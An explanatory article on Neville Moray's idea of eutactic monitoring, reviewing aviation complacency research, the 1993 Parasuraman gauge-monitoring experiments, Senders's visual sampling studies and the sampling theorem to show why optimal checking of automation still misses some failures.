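# Eutactic monitoring and why optimal checking of automation still misses rare failures

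## Complacency and the task of watching automation

In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, the psychologist Neville Moray used the term "eutactic monitoring" for checking an automated system exactly as often as is optimal, given how often the system fails, the time and effort a check takes, and the harm a missed failure does. Moray, partly with Toshiyuki Inagaki, argued that someone who monitors a highly reliable system optimally will still miss some of its failures, so a missed failure is not by itself evidence of complacency. They were responding to research that came mostly from aviation, where "complacency" had become a common explanation for a pilot's failure to notice that a machine had stopped working.

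### What the operator does

Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, describes the operator of an automated process as a supervisory controller, who watches the state of the system for the occasional failure and steps in when one occurs. The operator usually has other work to do at the same time and cannot look at everything at once.

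An autopilot holds an airliner at 2,000 feet while the pilots run through a checklist, and every so often one of them glances at the altimeter. Each glance is a *check*, which some authors call a *sample*. A check is one look at an automated system or its displays to see whether the system is working properly. The *checking rate* is the number of checks per minute or per hour. The *failure rate* is the number of times the autopilot fails per unit of time, and highly reliable automation has a low failure rate. If the autopilot stops holding altitude and the aircraft begins to sink, the altimeter shows the loss of height, and for a while a pilot who looks at it can still pull up. That interval is the *visible period*, the time during which a failure can be seen and still be caught. A failure that no check catches during the visible period is a *missed failure*.

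Something close to this happened on the night of 29 December 1972, when an Eastern Airlines Lockheed L-1011 was circling near Miami at 2,000 feet. Harris (2014) recounts in *Improving aircraft safety* that a bulb had blown in the landing gear display, and the whole crew had their heads down over it. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft began a gentle descent. An alarm sounded, but none of the crew noticed what was happening, and the aircraft crashed into the Everglades. In the terms just given, the autopilot failed, the failure had a visible period, and no check caught it in time. Unlike those terms, "complacency" refers to what the crew thought or felt.

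### Complacency as a state of mind

One early definition of complacency comes from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA opened in April 1976 under an agreement with the Federal Aviation Administration. Anyone in American aviation can send it a confidential report of an event that seemed to threaten safety. It received 1,464 reports in its first three months, most of them from pilots and other aircrew (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*). Analysts remove names from each report, summarise it and classify it. One of their categories of behaviour is complacency, which the ASRS coding manual defines as "self-satisfaction" that may lead a person to stop being watchful because of "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

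Most of that definition describes the pilot's state of mind. Self-satisfaction is a feeling, and the assumption that the system is in order is a belief. Poor vigilance appears only as a possible result. Because the assumption must be "unjustified", an analyst who applied the definition strictly would need to know both what the pilot had assumed and whether the pilot had good grounds for it. The definition gives no standard for how much checking would justify the assumption.

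In 1981 Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher who wrote widely on cockpit automation, defined complacency more briefly as a psychological state marked by "a low index of suspicion". Doctors use "index of suspicion" to mean how ready they are to suspect a particular disease, and Wiener's complacent pilot is likewise slow to suspect that anything is wrong. Wiener had noticed that the word "complacency" often appeared in ASRS reports and accident analyses, and in the title of his paper he asked whether the term was useful for air safety. According to Prinzel, he proposed that researchers begin studying complacency to find countermeasures.

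Until then, writers diagnosed complacency after the event. Prinzel's account of a crash at Detroit in August 1987 is typical. A Northwest Airlines DC-9-82 took off without its flaps and slats extended, and 154 people died. The crew had not used the taxi checklist, which would have had them confirm the setting, and the take-off warning system, which should have alerted them, was not working. Following an analysis by Charles Billings, Prinzel partly attributes the accident to the crew's "complacent reliance" on the automation. The evidence of complacency in this account is that the crew left out the check.

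ASRS reports suggest that distraction, rather than complacency, may explain many omitted checks. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's (2019) review of complacency research for the MITRE Corporation, describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 ASRS incidents from 1986 to 1992. Failure to monitor was the main problem among the errors they classified, and the most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less frequent reason. Reporting is voluntary, so the proportions may not hold for flying in general, but one of Gawron's examples, the Eastern Airlines crew preoccupied with a light bulb, plainly fits distraction better than over-reliance.

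Writers also did not agree on one definition of complacency. SKYbrary, an online reference work on aviation safety, describes critics' complaint that writers replace "complacency" with one label after another, such as overconfidence, self-satisfaction, confidence plus contentment, or loss of situation awareness. To study complacency experimentally, researchers first had to find something to measure.

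### Complacency as a score

Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman, psychologists at the Catholic University of America, wrote a questionnaire of 20 statements about everyday automation, for example that cash machines save people time, and had 139 undergraduates rate each on a five-point scale. A further 175 students gave similar results. The questionnaire measures a person's *potential* for complacency, which is a standing attitude rather than what the person does at a given moment. It has some predictive value. In a later experiment with 40 undergraduates, which Gawron summarises, those who scored above the median did worse at watching an automated system and at a manual tracking task. But scores also correlated at about 0.71 with another questionnaire, on everyday lapses such as failing to notice signposts, and at about 0.60 with a measure of proneness to boredom. People who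 score high may therefore simply be more absent-minded in general.

The other method was to let automation fail and count how many failures people caught. Thackray and Touchstone did this in 1989 with a simulated air traffic control task. An automated aid gave advice on avoiding collisions between aircraft and failed twice in a two-hour session, once early and once late. Participants responded to both failures, somewhat slowly to the first and faster to the second, whereas people made complacent by reliable automation should have missed them. Parasuraman and his colleagues thought complacency had not appeared because the participants had only one job, while the pilots in ASRS reports of complacency were typically doing several, and because the session may have been too short.

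*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments, with 40 participants in all, that became the standard demonstration of complacency. The group had detailed the procedure for the first, which had 24 participants aged 19 to 43, a year earlier in a report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992).

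Their prediction came from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form a view of a device when they first meet it, and if it behaves the same way each time after that, the view hardens and they stop questioning it. Complacency should therefore depend on how consistently the automation performed as well as how often it failed. Automation that failed at a steady rate should make people complacent, and automation whose reliability kept changing should keep them alert.

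Participants did three tasks at once on a personal computer, using a version of a NASA test battery. In the tracking task, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circular target in the centre of a window. In the fuel task, they switched pumps on and off to keep two main tanks at a set level, while flow rates varied and a pump occasionally stopped working. In the third task, they watched four engine gauges for temperature and pressure. According to a companion report on the battery by Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, the researchers wanted tasks that resembled a crew's work but that non-pilots could also do, and they tended to favour experimental control where it conflicted with realism.

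Participants always did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand, while a computer routine handled the gauges. Each gauge's pointer normally wavered around the middle of its scale. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, a pointer shifted off centre to represent an engine malfunction. The routine usually detected the malfunction, lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on and the pointer stayed off centre until the participant noticed and pressed the key for that gauge, which immediately re-centred the pointer. If the participant did not respond, the program reset the gauge ten seconds after the malfunction began.

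An automation failure here is therefore an engine malfunction that the routine did not detect, and it stays visible for ten seconds. A participant who could spot a shifted pointer at a glance and looked at the gauges at least once every ten seconds would have caught every failure. With longer gaps, some failures could start and end between looks.

The experimenters varied how many malfunctions the routine caught and whether that number stayed the same across ten-minute blocks. The hourly rates in the last column follow from the counts per block.

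| Condition | Reliability of the automation | Failures left to the participant, per 10 minutes | Failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 87.5% (14 of 16 malfunctions) | 2 | 12 |
| Constant, low | 56.25% (9 of 16 malfunctions) | 7 | 42 |
| Variable | Alternating between the two levels | 2 and 7 by turns | 27 on average |

Even in the "high" condition, the automation failed once every five minutes on average, which no airline would tolerate in an autopilot. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged this gap and suggested that complacency could still limit performance when automation is between 99% and 100% reliable, a range they had not tested.

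Before the experiment, participants practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, with instructions to give each equal attention. The experimenters then told them that the gauges were now automated and that they should concentrate on tracking and fuel. They added that the automation was not completely reliable, and that participants had to supervise it and respond to any malfunction it failed to detect. Each person completed four thirty-minute sessions. For the last twenty minutes of the fourth session, the experimenters switched the automation off altogether to simulate a catastrophic failure.

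The constant and variable groups did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. After the fourth block, the variable group was catching more than 80% of failures, while the constant group stayed low throughout. Overall, participants with constant reliability detected 33% of the automation failures and those with variable reliability detected 82%. When the routine shut down at the end, the constant group improved but never matched the variable group.

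The experimenters were more surprised that, within the constant group, the high- and low-reliability subgroups did not differ significantly. They used this result to reject the objection that the variable group did better merely because seeing more failures kept it alert. If that were so, people with seven failures per block should have outperformed people with two, and they did not. The comparison is weak, though, because it sets two subgroups of an already small sample against each other, and a participant with two failures in a block could score only 0, 50 or 100%.

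The other controls are more convincing. During practice, when both groups watched the gauges by hand while doing the other two tasks, they detected malfunctions at similarly high rates, so the constant group did not start out worse at seeing a shifted pointer. The heavy workload alone cannot explain the constant group's 33% detection rate, since the variable group carried the same load. Response times did not differ, so the variable group was not trading speed for accuracy. Tracking and fuel management were equally good in all conditions, so as far as those scores can show, the variable group did not detect more malfunctions by neglecting the other two tasks.

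In the second experiment, participants had nothing to do but watch the gauges, and they detected close to 100% of the automation failures, whether reliability was constant or variable. A shifted pointer was thus easy to see for anyone looking at it. Participants in the first experiment missed failures because they were attending to something else when the pointer moved, or because they looked at the gauges without taking them in.

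Later studies by the same group supported this finding. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the gauges from the side of the screen to the centre, and, as Prinzel reports, people monitoring automation of constant reliability still missed failures. Since real automation does not fail every few minutes, *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) tested a system that failed once in a thirty-minute session. More people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, both with a simple task and with a complex one done alongside other tasks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it.

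The meaning of "complacency" had shifted between Wiener's definition and these experiments. The 1993 study measured the percentage of failures that participants detected, and Parasuraman and colleagues attributed a low percentage to complacency. They did not measure self-satisfaction or ask participants how suspicious they were of the gauges. They presented the results as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Some later work defined complacency as the poor detection itself. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, in an experiment with 120 people who were not pilots, define automation-induced complacency as "inability to detect an automation malfunction".

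People supervising automation of constant reliability missed two in three of its failures, although they knew it could fail and had instructions to watch for failures. Each failure was in plain view for ten seconds, and people with no other task caught nearly all of them. It is therefore easy to infer from the scores that the first group had been complacent.

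## Complacent, sceptical and eutactic monitoring

Moray and Inagaki objected to that inference. In "Attention and complacency" (*Theoretical Issues in Ergonomics Science*, 2000), they argued that researchers cannot prove complacency until they have specified optimal behaviour. Moray returned to the subject in "Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour" (*International Journal of Industrial Ergonomics*, 2003). Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto's Cognitive Engineering Laboratory, soon tried to apply the idea to the gauge-watching task from the 1993 experiments. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), they take from Moray's papers the point that complacency implies "under-sampling, not missed signals".

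### The three categories

Moray calls monitoring *complacent* when someone checks less often than is optimal, *sceptical* when they check more often, and *eutactic* when they check at the optimal rate. For example, if the optimal rate for checking an autopilot's altitude is 20 checks an hour, a pilot who makes 10 is complacent, one who makes 40 is sceptical and one who makes 20 is eutactic.

Nobody will match the optimal rate exactly, so applying the definition requires deciding how close is close enough. Bagheri and Jamieson converted each participant's pattern of looking into a cost and tested whether it was significantly above the lowest possible cost. This makes sense because a smooth cost curve is nearly flat around its lowest point. If the optimal rate is 20 checks an hour, a pilot who makes 19 or 21 does almost as well, so there is little reason to call the first complacent and the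 second sceptical.

The optimal rate also depends on what else the operator has to do. In the second of the 1993 experiments, participants had only the gauges to watch, so watching them more or less constantly was optimal. In the first experiment, constant watching would have left the tracking target and the fuel tanks unattended, so it could well have counted as sceptical. In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the only drawback of looking at the gauges is what the operator may miss on the other displays in the meantime.

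Before Moray, the complacency literature had described one monitoring fault, which was checking too little. The sceptical category adds the opposite fault. A pilot who watches the altimeter almost constantly may catch every autopilot failure but give too little attention to other traffic, the fuel and the radio. If only the detection of autopilot failures were scored, this pilot would rank above the complacent and eutactic ones.

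Moray defines complacency by the operator's checking policy, meaning the rule or habit that determines when the operator looks. The two older approaches identified it by the operator's state of mind or by the percentage of failures detected. Under Moray's definition, a nervous pilot can be complacent, and so can one who has never missed a failure. To classify an operator as complacent, sceptical or eutactic, an investigator needs to know how often that person checked and how often would have been optimal. The 1993 study reported how many failures people caught, which gives neither figure.

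Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word on moral grounds. *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them as saying that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design.

### The word "eutactic"

"Eutactic" comes from the Greek *eutaktos*, "well ordered", a compound of *eu*, "well", and *tassein*, "to arrange". The name suits an operator who has to watch several displays. Bagheri and Jamieson, citing a 1999 paper by Moray and Inagaki, describe one of the operator's main jobs as managing attention so that each display gets looked at often enough.

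Some citations misspell "eutactic" as "eutectic". Bagheri and Jamieson do so both in their text and in their reference to Moray's 2003 paper, whose title has "eutactic". In metallurgy, a eutectic mixture is the one that melts at a lower temperature than any other mixture of the same metals. A reader could take the misspelling for a deliberate metaphor, since a eutectic alloy sits at the minimum of a melting curve much as the optimal checking rate sits at the minimum of a cost curve. Because both spellings are in use, it helps to search the literature for each.

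### Four pilots

The definition has some surprising consequences. In the examples that follow, the optimal rate is still one check every three minutes and the visible period is two minutes. The autopilot fails on average once in 1,000 hours, at times unrelated to when the pilot looks.

A pilot who checks the altimeter every six minutes, half as often as is optimal, is complacent in Moray's sense, even if the pilot catches a failure. Suppose the autopilot stops holding altitude, and a minute later the pilot happens to look and pulls up. The failure would have been visible for two minutes, so with six minutes between checks, the chance of catching it was one in three. Detection scores would count this as a success, and a safety report might praise the pilot's alertness.

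More often, a complacent pilot is lucky because the autopilot does not fail at all. Over 100 hours of flying, there is about a 90% chance that it will work throughout. If it does, a pilot who never looked at the altimeter will finish with the same clean record as one who checked every three minutes. When automation is highly reliable, people can be complacent for years without a bad outcome to reveal it, and their colleagues may take the clean record as proof of good habits.

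Moray cared most about the reverse case. A pilot checks the autopilot every three minutes, as the analysts recommend. The autopilot fails ten seconds after one check, and the failure is visible for only two minutes, so the next check comes fifty seconds too late. By Moray's definition this pilot was eutactic and the monitoring was not at fault, but even optimal checking sometimes misses a failure. An investigator who inferred complacency from the missed failure would be wrong, and by the same reasoning would wrongly conclude that the lucky pilot was not complacent.

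If a pilot makes the right number of checks on average, regular checks catch more failures than irregular ones, as long as the failures are unrelated to the pilot's routine. A burglar can exploit a night watchman's predictable rounds, but an autopilot's failures aren't timed to avoid checks. A check exactly every three minutes catches two failures in three. If the pilot makes the same 20 checks an hour at random moments, some fall close together and others leave long gaps, and the chance of catching a failure drops to 1 − e<sup>−2/3</sup>, or just under a half. Predictable timing hurts only if the failures are related to the schedule. For instance, a pilot who always looks just before changing the autopilot's mode will do badly if the autopilot tends to fail just after a change.

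Uneven checking is a more realistic worry. A pilot could check every ninety seconds for the first half of each hour and never in the second half, which still averages 20 checks an hour. This pilot would catch every failure in the first thirty minutes and none in the last thirty, so half of them overall, compared with two-thirds for evenly spaced checks. In the 1996 experiment with a single failure, people caught early failures more often than late ones. A drop in checking over time would produce this kind of result, but it could also come from people who kept looking and took in less.

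An average rate is not quite enough to define eutactic monitoring. An optimal rate assumes some pattern of checks, so a pilot who reaches the same average with a different pattern is not necessarily monitoring optimally. Bagheri and Jamieson assumed that the operator looks at each display at regular intervals, and in their pilot tests they used a metronome to make people do so. This was a fair simplification for the gauges, since the malfunctions came at random and without any warning on the screen. They expected it to fit the fuel task less well, because people would look more often as the fuel level neared its limit. They suggested that a model in which the interval depends on the distance from the limit might have been better, though much more complex. An operator who followed such a model could check less often on average than one who checked at regular intervals and still do the job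 better. It is safer to read Moray's categories as describing the whole monitoring policy, with the rate as a convenient summary wherever failures give no warning.

The last pilot checks at the optimal rate because two errors cancel. The autopilot fails once in 1,000 hours, so if a missed failure costs the airline $1 million on average, a pilot who never checked would lose it an average of $1,000 an hour. This pilot believes that the autopilot fails only once in 10,000 hours but that a miss would cost $10 million, which gives the same expected loss. The optimal rate depends on the failure rate and the cost of a miss only through their product, so if the pilot judges the cost of a check correctly, the pilot still settles on one check every three minutes.

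This pilot is eutactic by Moray's definition. The older definitions would suggest complacency, because a pilot who thinks the autopilot is ten times more reliable than it is has an unjustified assumption about the system and a low index of suspicion. I would not say the pilot monitors well in every sense, because the good result is fragile.

Correcting one of the pilot's false beliefs can make the monitoring worse. Suppose the airline publishes the true failure rate. The pilot believes it but still exaggerates the harm, so they now estimate the expected loss at $10,000 an hour and start checking far too often.

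A single error is more common than two that cancel. A pilot who judges the harm correctly but has read in the manufacturer's manual that the autopilot fails once in 10,000 hours, when it actually fails more often, will check too rarely. The pilot will be slow to discover the mistake from experience, because even at the true rate there is better than a one-in-three chance of flying 1,000 hours without a failure. Bagheri and Jamieson derive their optimum from the characteristics of the tasks, and by that kind of benchmark the pilot is complacent. If the optimum were based on what the pilot had been led to believe, the same pilot would be eutactic. The task-based benchmark is better for deciding whether the monitoring needs to change, and the belief-based one is better for deciding whether the pilot did anything wrong. When investigators use the task-based benchmark, "complacent" no longer implies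 that the pilot was at fault.

### Eutactic monitoring and calibrated trust

Eutactic monitoring can be mistaken for *calibrated trust*, which is trust that matches what the automation can do. In a 2004 paper, John Lee and Katrina See gave the standard definition of trust in automation as an attitude, roughly the expectation that the automation will help people reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose.

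At first, the two ideas correspond closely. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, place the best level of trust between too little and too much. They also call too much trust "complacency" and associate too little with constant, unnecessary monitoring, which is close to what Moray means by scepticism.

But trust concerns the machine, while the optimal checking rate also depends on the situation. An autopilot that is equally reliable at 37,000 feet over the ocean and at 2,000 feet over the Everglades deserves the same trust in both places. At 2,000 feet, though, the pilot has much less time to catch a descent, so the optimal checking rate changes even if the pilot's trust stays perfectly calibrated. A pilot can also know exactly how often the autopilot fails and still check too rarely, because they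 underestimate the harm a failure could do or find the checks tedious. The pilot whose two errors cancelled had badly calibrated trust but eutactic monitoring.

Ranes and colleagues, at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, tested whether people's trust determines what they do. Their participants were 17 Army aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours, working on a descendant of the NASA task battery used in the 1993 experiments. In each of four trials lasting about five minutes, the aviators had four tasks to do at once (watching gauges, communications, tracking and resource management). They could hand any task to automation whenever they liked, and the program prompted them to do so when their performance slipped. The automation was 70% reliable in two of the trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

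Before the trials, the aviators completed a six-item questionnaire on their general readiness to trust technology. After each trial, they completed a twelve-item checklist on their trust in this automation. Aviators who scored high on the questionnaire tended to score high on the checklist. Neither score predicted how long they kept the automation switched on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they followed the prompts. The automation's reliability had no detectable effect on its use either.

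The task and the workload did make a difference. Counting each aviator's four trials separately, aviators had 68 chances to hand over each task unprompted. They did so 59 times for resource management and 51 times for tracking, but only 25 times for communications and 24 times for the gauges. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload higher.

Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link between trust and use, and the difference between 70% and 90% reliability may have been too small to matter to busy aviators. The study still gives good reason not to use a trust questionnaire as a substitute for measuring behaviour. It provides less evidence about monitoring, because an aviator who hands over the tracking task may watch it closely or ignore it, and the two would look the same in a log of when the automation was on. Ranes and colleagues suspect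 that the aviators kept watching, since using the automation did not lower their workload ratings. They also recorded the aviators' eye movements, which could help show how often each one checked, but left them out of the analysis.

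## Why optimal checking misses some failures

Moray and Inagaki's claim that a eutactic pilot can miss a failure rests on everyday facts about looking at things. Broken into steps, their argument has five premises:

1. A person attends to one source of information at a time.
2. Checking the automation takes time from other tasks.
3. The more rarely the automation fails, the less often the operator should check it.
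4. Checks made at intervals leave gaps in which nobody is looking.
5. A failure can begin and end inside a gap, or do its harm there.

An operator who checks at the optimal rate will therefore miss some failures. A missed failure may make it more likely that the operator was checking too rarely, but it does not prove this, because an optimal operator could have missed the same failure.

### One source at a time

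People see fine detail only with the fovea, a small patch at the centre of the retina, so they have to look directly at a gauge to read it and cannot read two widely separated gauges at once. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, called sampling overt when an onlooker can see it happen, as with these eye movements, and covert when the switching happens inside the head, for example between a sound and a sight.

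Whether people can covertly attend to two things at once was an old dispute. Senders and colleagues cited experiments in which, if two signals came too close together, the response to the second was up to 150 milliseconds late, as though the first response had to finish before the second could start. But the psychologist Paulhan reported in 1887 that he could recite one familiar poem while writing out another, with little interference, and Donald Hebb later pointed out that people argue while driving. Senders and colleagues replied that rapidly alternating between two tasks often looks like doing both at once.

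Moray and Inagaki's argument depends only on the claim about eyes, so it doesn't require an answer. If the altimeter and the fuel gauge can't be read at the same time, the operator has to alternate between them.

The assumption that a pilot must look at an instrument to notice a failure has exceptions. A pilot can hear an alarm while looking anywhere, although the Eastern Airlines crew did not notice theirs. A pilot may also see a pointer move at the edge of vision and turn to look at it. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, tracked the eyes of 86 university students who watched videos of six dials and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked line. The students looked more at pointers that were moving fast, perhaps because they noticed the movement in their peripheral vision. But the fastest movements occurred only on dials whose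 pointers were generally active, and the students could have learned to look at those dials often. So the result does not show how much peripheral vision helped. The assumption is safest for a silent instrument that has to be read and does not move conspicuously when something goes wrong.

### The time a check takes

When an operator has other tasks, each look at the automation takes time from them. Participants in the second of the 1993 experiments had only the gauges to watch, so they could look at them constantly. Moray and Inagaki's argument therefore does not apply when an operator in that position misses a plainly visible failure.

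When sources do compete, the distance between them also affects where people look. Eisma and colleagues showed each student seven ninety-second videos of the same six kinds of dial, arranged differently each time. In the easiest arrangement, the dials with the fastest-moving pointers were in the middle of the screen, and students looked at the fastest dial 0.55 times a second and the slowest 0.13 times. In the hardest arrangement, the fast dials were towards the corners, and the rates were 0.43 and 0.25. The dials mattered equally for the task in both cases, but students looked less at the ones that were awkward to reach and more at slow ones that were on the way.

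All of this took place on one screen less than a metre from the student's face. In a control room, an operator may have to turn round or call up a page on a computer to check something, so the time a check takes depends on the room as well as the operator.

### Rarer failures, fewer checks

The case for checking reliable automation less often is that a check seldom finds anything. Under this policy, the more reliable the automation is, the longer the gaps between checks.

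The pilot in the earlier examples checks the autopilot every three minutes. The autopilot fails once in 1,000 hours, and each failure is visible for two minutes. The chance that any one check finds a failure in progress is two minutes in 60,000, or one in 30,000. At 20 checks an hour, the pilot will catch a failure once every 1,500 hours on average. If the autopilot failed once in 10,000 hours instead, each check would take just as long but be a tenth as likely to find a failure. When failures are rare enough, the pilot's time is better spent on other tasks. How rare depends on how much a check takes away from those tasks and how much harm a missed failure would do.

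The premise is not true of every model, however. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson worked out the best way to divide attention among the tasks and found that it does not depend on how reliable the automation is. This can happen if checking has no downside until it starts to interfere with the other tasks. The operator should then look at the gauges as often as the other tasks comfortably allow, whether failures are frequent or rare.

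This probably would not hold for automation that almost never fails. The experiments with those gauges had 12 to 42 automation failures an hour, which is frequent enough to make checking the gauges a good use of any spare second. At one failure in 1,000 hours, even a small loss from each check would add up to more than the benefit of checking. Still, Bagheri and Jamieson's result means that researchers cannot assume the optimal checking rate falls with the failure rate in a given experiment. They have to calculate it for that task.

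Without this premise, the argument covers fewer cases, but its conclusion still holds. An optimal operator will miss failures whenever the best interval between checks is longer than the time a failure stays visible, regardless of why the interval is that long.

### How often a gauge needs a look

Intermittent checks leave gaps almost by definition. To set a standard for how long those gaps may be, Moray and Inagaki used the *sampling theorem*, a result in communication theory associated with Harry Nyquist and Claude Shannon.

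A signal is anything that varies over time, such as the reading on a gauge. Any ordinary signal is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, and the highest frequency present is its *bandwidth*, written *W*. Under the theorem, samples taken at a steady rate of more than 2*W* a second are enough to reconstruct the signal exactly, even between samples.

Suppose a pointer swings smoothly from side to side once every 20 seconds, a frequency of 0.05 hertz (cycles per second). Someone who looks every 20 seconds always finds it at the same point in its swing and may think it is standing still. Someone who looks every 15 seconds sees it in different places, but the readings fit a false, slower swing that takes a minute. Someone who looks slightly more often than every 10 seconds has enough readings to recover the true swing. Looking exactly every 10 seconds can fail, because every look may come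 as the pointer passes the middle. People who apply the theorem to human watching usually ignore this exception and give the required rate as 2*W*.

A gauge with a bandwidth of 0.05 hertz therefore needs 0.1 looks a second, or one every 10 seconds. Now suppose something goes wrong. The pointer jumps to the wrong part of the scale, stays there for 4 seconds and jumps back. The fault is as likely to begin at one moment in the 10-second interval as at any other. If it begins in the last 4 seconds before a look, the operator sees it, and if it begins earlier, it has gone by the time the operator looks. The probability of a miss is

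1 − visible period / interval = 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

An operator who follows the standard exactly misses six such faults in ten on average. The chance of catching five out of five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The formula applies when a fault is visible for less time than the interval between looks. If it is visible for at least that long, the operator will look at least once while it is visible, so the probability of a miss is zero.

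| Fault visible for | Missed with a look every 5 s | Missed with a look every 10 s | Missed with a look every 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 4 s | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 s | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 12 s | 0% | 0% | 40% |

These figures assume that an instant's look is enough and that the operator always recognises the fault. If the operator must look for half a second while the fault is present, the look has to start within the first 3.5 seconds of the 4-second fault, and the chance of missing it rises to 65%. If the operator also overlooks one fault in ten while looking straight at it, the chance is nearly 69%. The formula therefore gives the minimum chance of a miss when looks are regular.

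### Why a sufficient rate is not enough

If one look every 10 seconds captures everything the gauge does, it seems contradictory that those looks can miss a fault lasting 4 seconds.

The theorem applies only to signals that contain no frequency above *W*, and such signals vary smoothly. It does not cover a sudden jump, which contains arbitrarily high frequencies. The figure of 0.05 hertz described how the pointer moved while everything was working and did not cover how it would move in a fault.

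A pointer that stayed within its bandwidth could not move like the faulty one. If it never leaves the scale and has no frequency above 0.05 hertz, it gets from the middle to the end fastest by following a 0.05-hertz sine wave that spans the whole scale. This takes a quarter of a cycle, or 5 seconds, so getting there and back takes at least 10 seconds, which is also the interval between looks. The faulty pointer makes the same trip in 4 seconds and stands still at the far end for most of that time.

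To be certain of seeing the fault, the operator would have to look at least once every 4 seconds, or 15 times a minute instead of 6. That rate depends on how long the fault lasts, not on the gauge's normal bandwidth. An operator who doesn't know how short a fault might be can't know what rate would guarantee seeing it.

Even for a smooth signal, sampling at the rate the theorem requires does not guarantee that a pilot will catch a failure in time. Reconstructing the signal between two samples requires later samples as well as earlier ones. An engineer with a complete recording has both. A pilot needs to know promptly that a reading has crossed a limit, but may be able to work this out only several looks later.

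### Senders's dials

The sampling theorem was designed for communication channels, but an experiment John Senders published in 1964 gives evidence that it is relevant to people too. Five students watched four dials whose pointers moved at random, with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 hertz, and pressed a key when a pointer crossed a set value. They did this for an hour a day for 30 days, while a camera filmed samples of their eye movements.

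Eisma and colleagues report that the students looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44*W* times per second, while the theorem requires 2*W*. For the dial with a bandwidth of 0.32 hertz, the theorem requires 0.64 looks a second, and by the fitted line the students made about 0.83. Nobody had told them the bandwidths, so they must have learned from practice how quickly each dial fluctuated and divided their looks accordingly.

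Observers matched the theorem much less closely in later experiments with six dials, whose bandwidths ran from 0.03 to 0.48 hertz. Five high school students, after at least ten hours of training, looked at each dial about 0.18 + 0.61*W* times a second, where *W* is the dial's bandwidth in hertz. They looked at the slowest dial roughly three times as often as the theorem requires and at the fastest about half as often. The six bandwidths add up to 1.2 hertz, the same as the original four, so the theorem requires 2.4 looks a second in total for either set. By the fitted lines, observers made about 3.1 looks a second with four dials and 1.8 with six. Senders suggested that people had trouble remembering where the very slow pointers were, so they went back to them and looked less at the fast ones.

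Another explanation is that people read a pointer's speed as well as its position. If each look yields both, the theorem requires only half as many looks, *W* a second instead of 2*W*. This would account for the fastest of the six dials, which got 0.47 looks a second against a requirement of 0.48. It does not account for the slow dials, or for the much steeper line in the experiment with four dials. The halved rate would also make the misses that Moray and Inagaki describe more frequent. An operator skilled enough to read the pointer's speed would need to look at the 0.05-hertz gauge only every 20 seconds, and would miss the 4-second fault 80% of the time.

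Eisma and colleagues' students watched dials with the same six bandwidths as in Senders's six-dial experiments and produced nearly the same line. The newer experiment also recorded where each pointer was at every moment, which the equipment of the 1960s could not do, so it could measure how many crossings people caught. The students pressed the bar within half a second of only about half of them. For the slowest dial the figure was 31%, the lowest of the six, although they looked at it at least twice as often as the theorem requires. Some of those misses may be timing errors, since it is hard to tell exactly when a slow pointer reaches the threshold. Still, even with smooth signals of known bandwidth, looking more often than the theorem requires did not ensure that people responded in time.

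The recordings also showed that people look at irregular intervals. A student was two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the line as when it was 45 degrees away. Senders had expected something like this, and the 1966 report for NASA included models in which the time until the next look depends on the last reading. This approach suits a reading that drifts towards a limit, like the fuel levels in the 1993 experiment, but it does not help catch a fault that arrives without warning. If the pointer stays in the middle of the scale until it jumps, the operator has no reason to look again soon, and looking less often at safe readings lengthens the gap in which the jump can occur unseen.

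Senders's work gives the standard limited support. It shows that practised people watching a few randomly varying dials look more often at the ones that change faster, and that in one arrangement they looked at about the rate the theorem requires. It did not test whether that rate is best for catching faults.

### Displays without a known bandwidth

To use the theorem as a standard for real work, an investigator needs to know the bandwidth of real displays. Hardly anyone does, because nobody sets the highest frequency in a signal such as an aircraft's oil temperature. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets it. Eisma and colleagues, for example, made each pointer's movement by adding together between 21 and 41 sine waves, so they knew its highest frequency.

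In an early study, Paul Fitts and his colleagues recorded where 40 pilots looked while landing and took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Moray later suggested that the pilots might have looked most at certain instruments because those instruments' pointers moved fastest, which would fit Senders's results. Fitts's team had not recorded the instrument readings, so nobody could find out which explanation was right.

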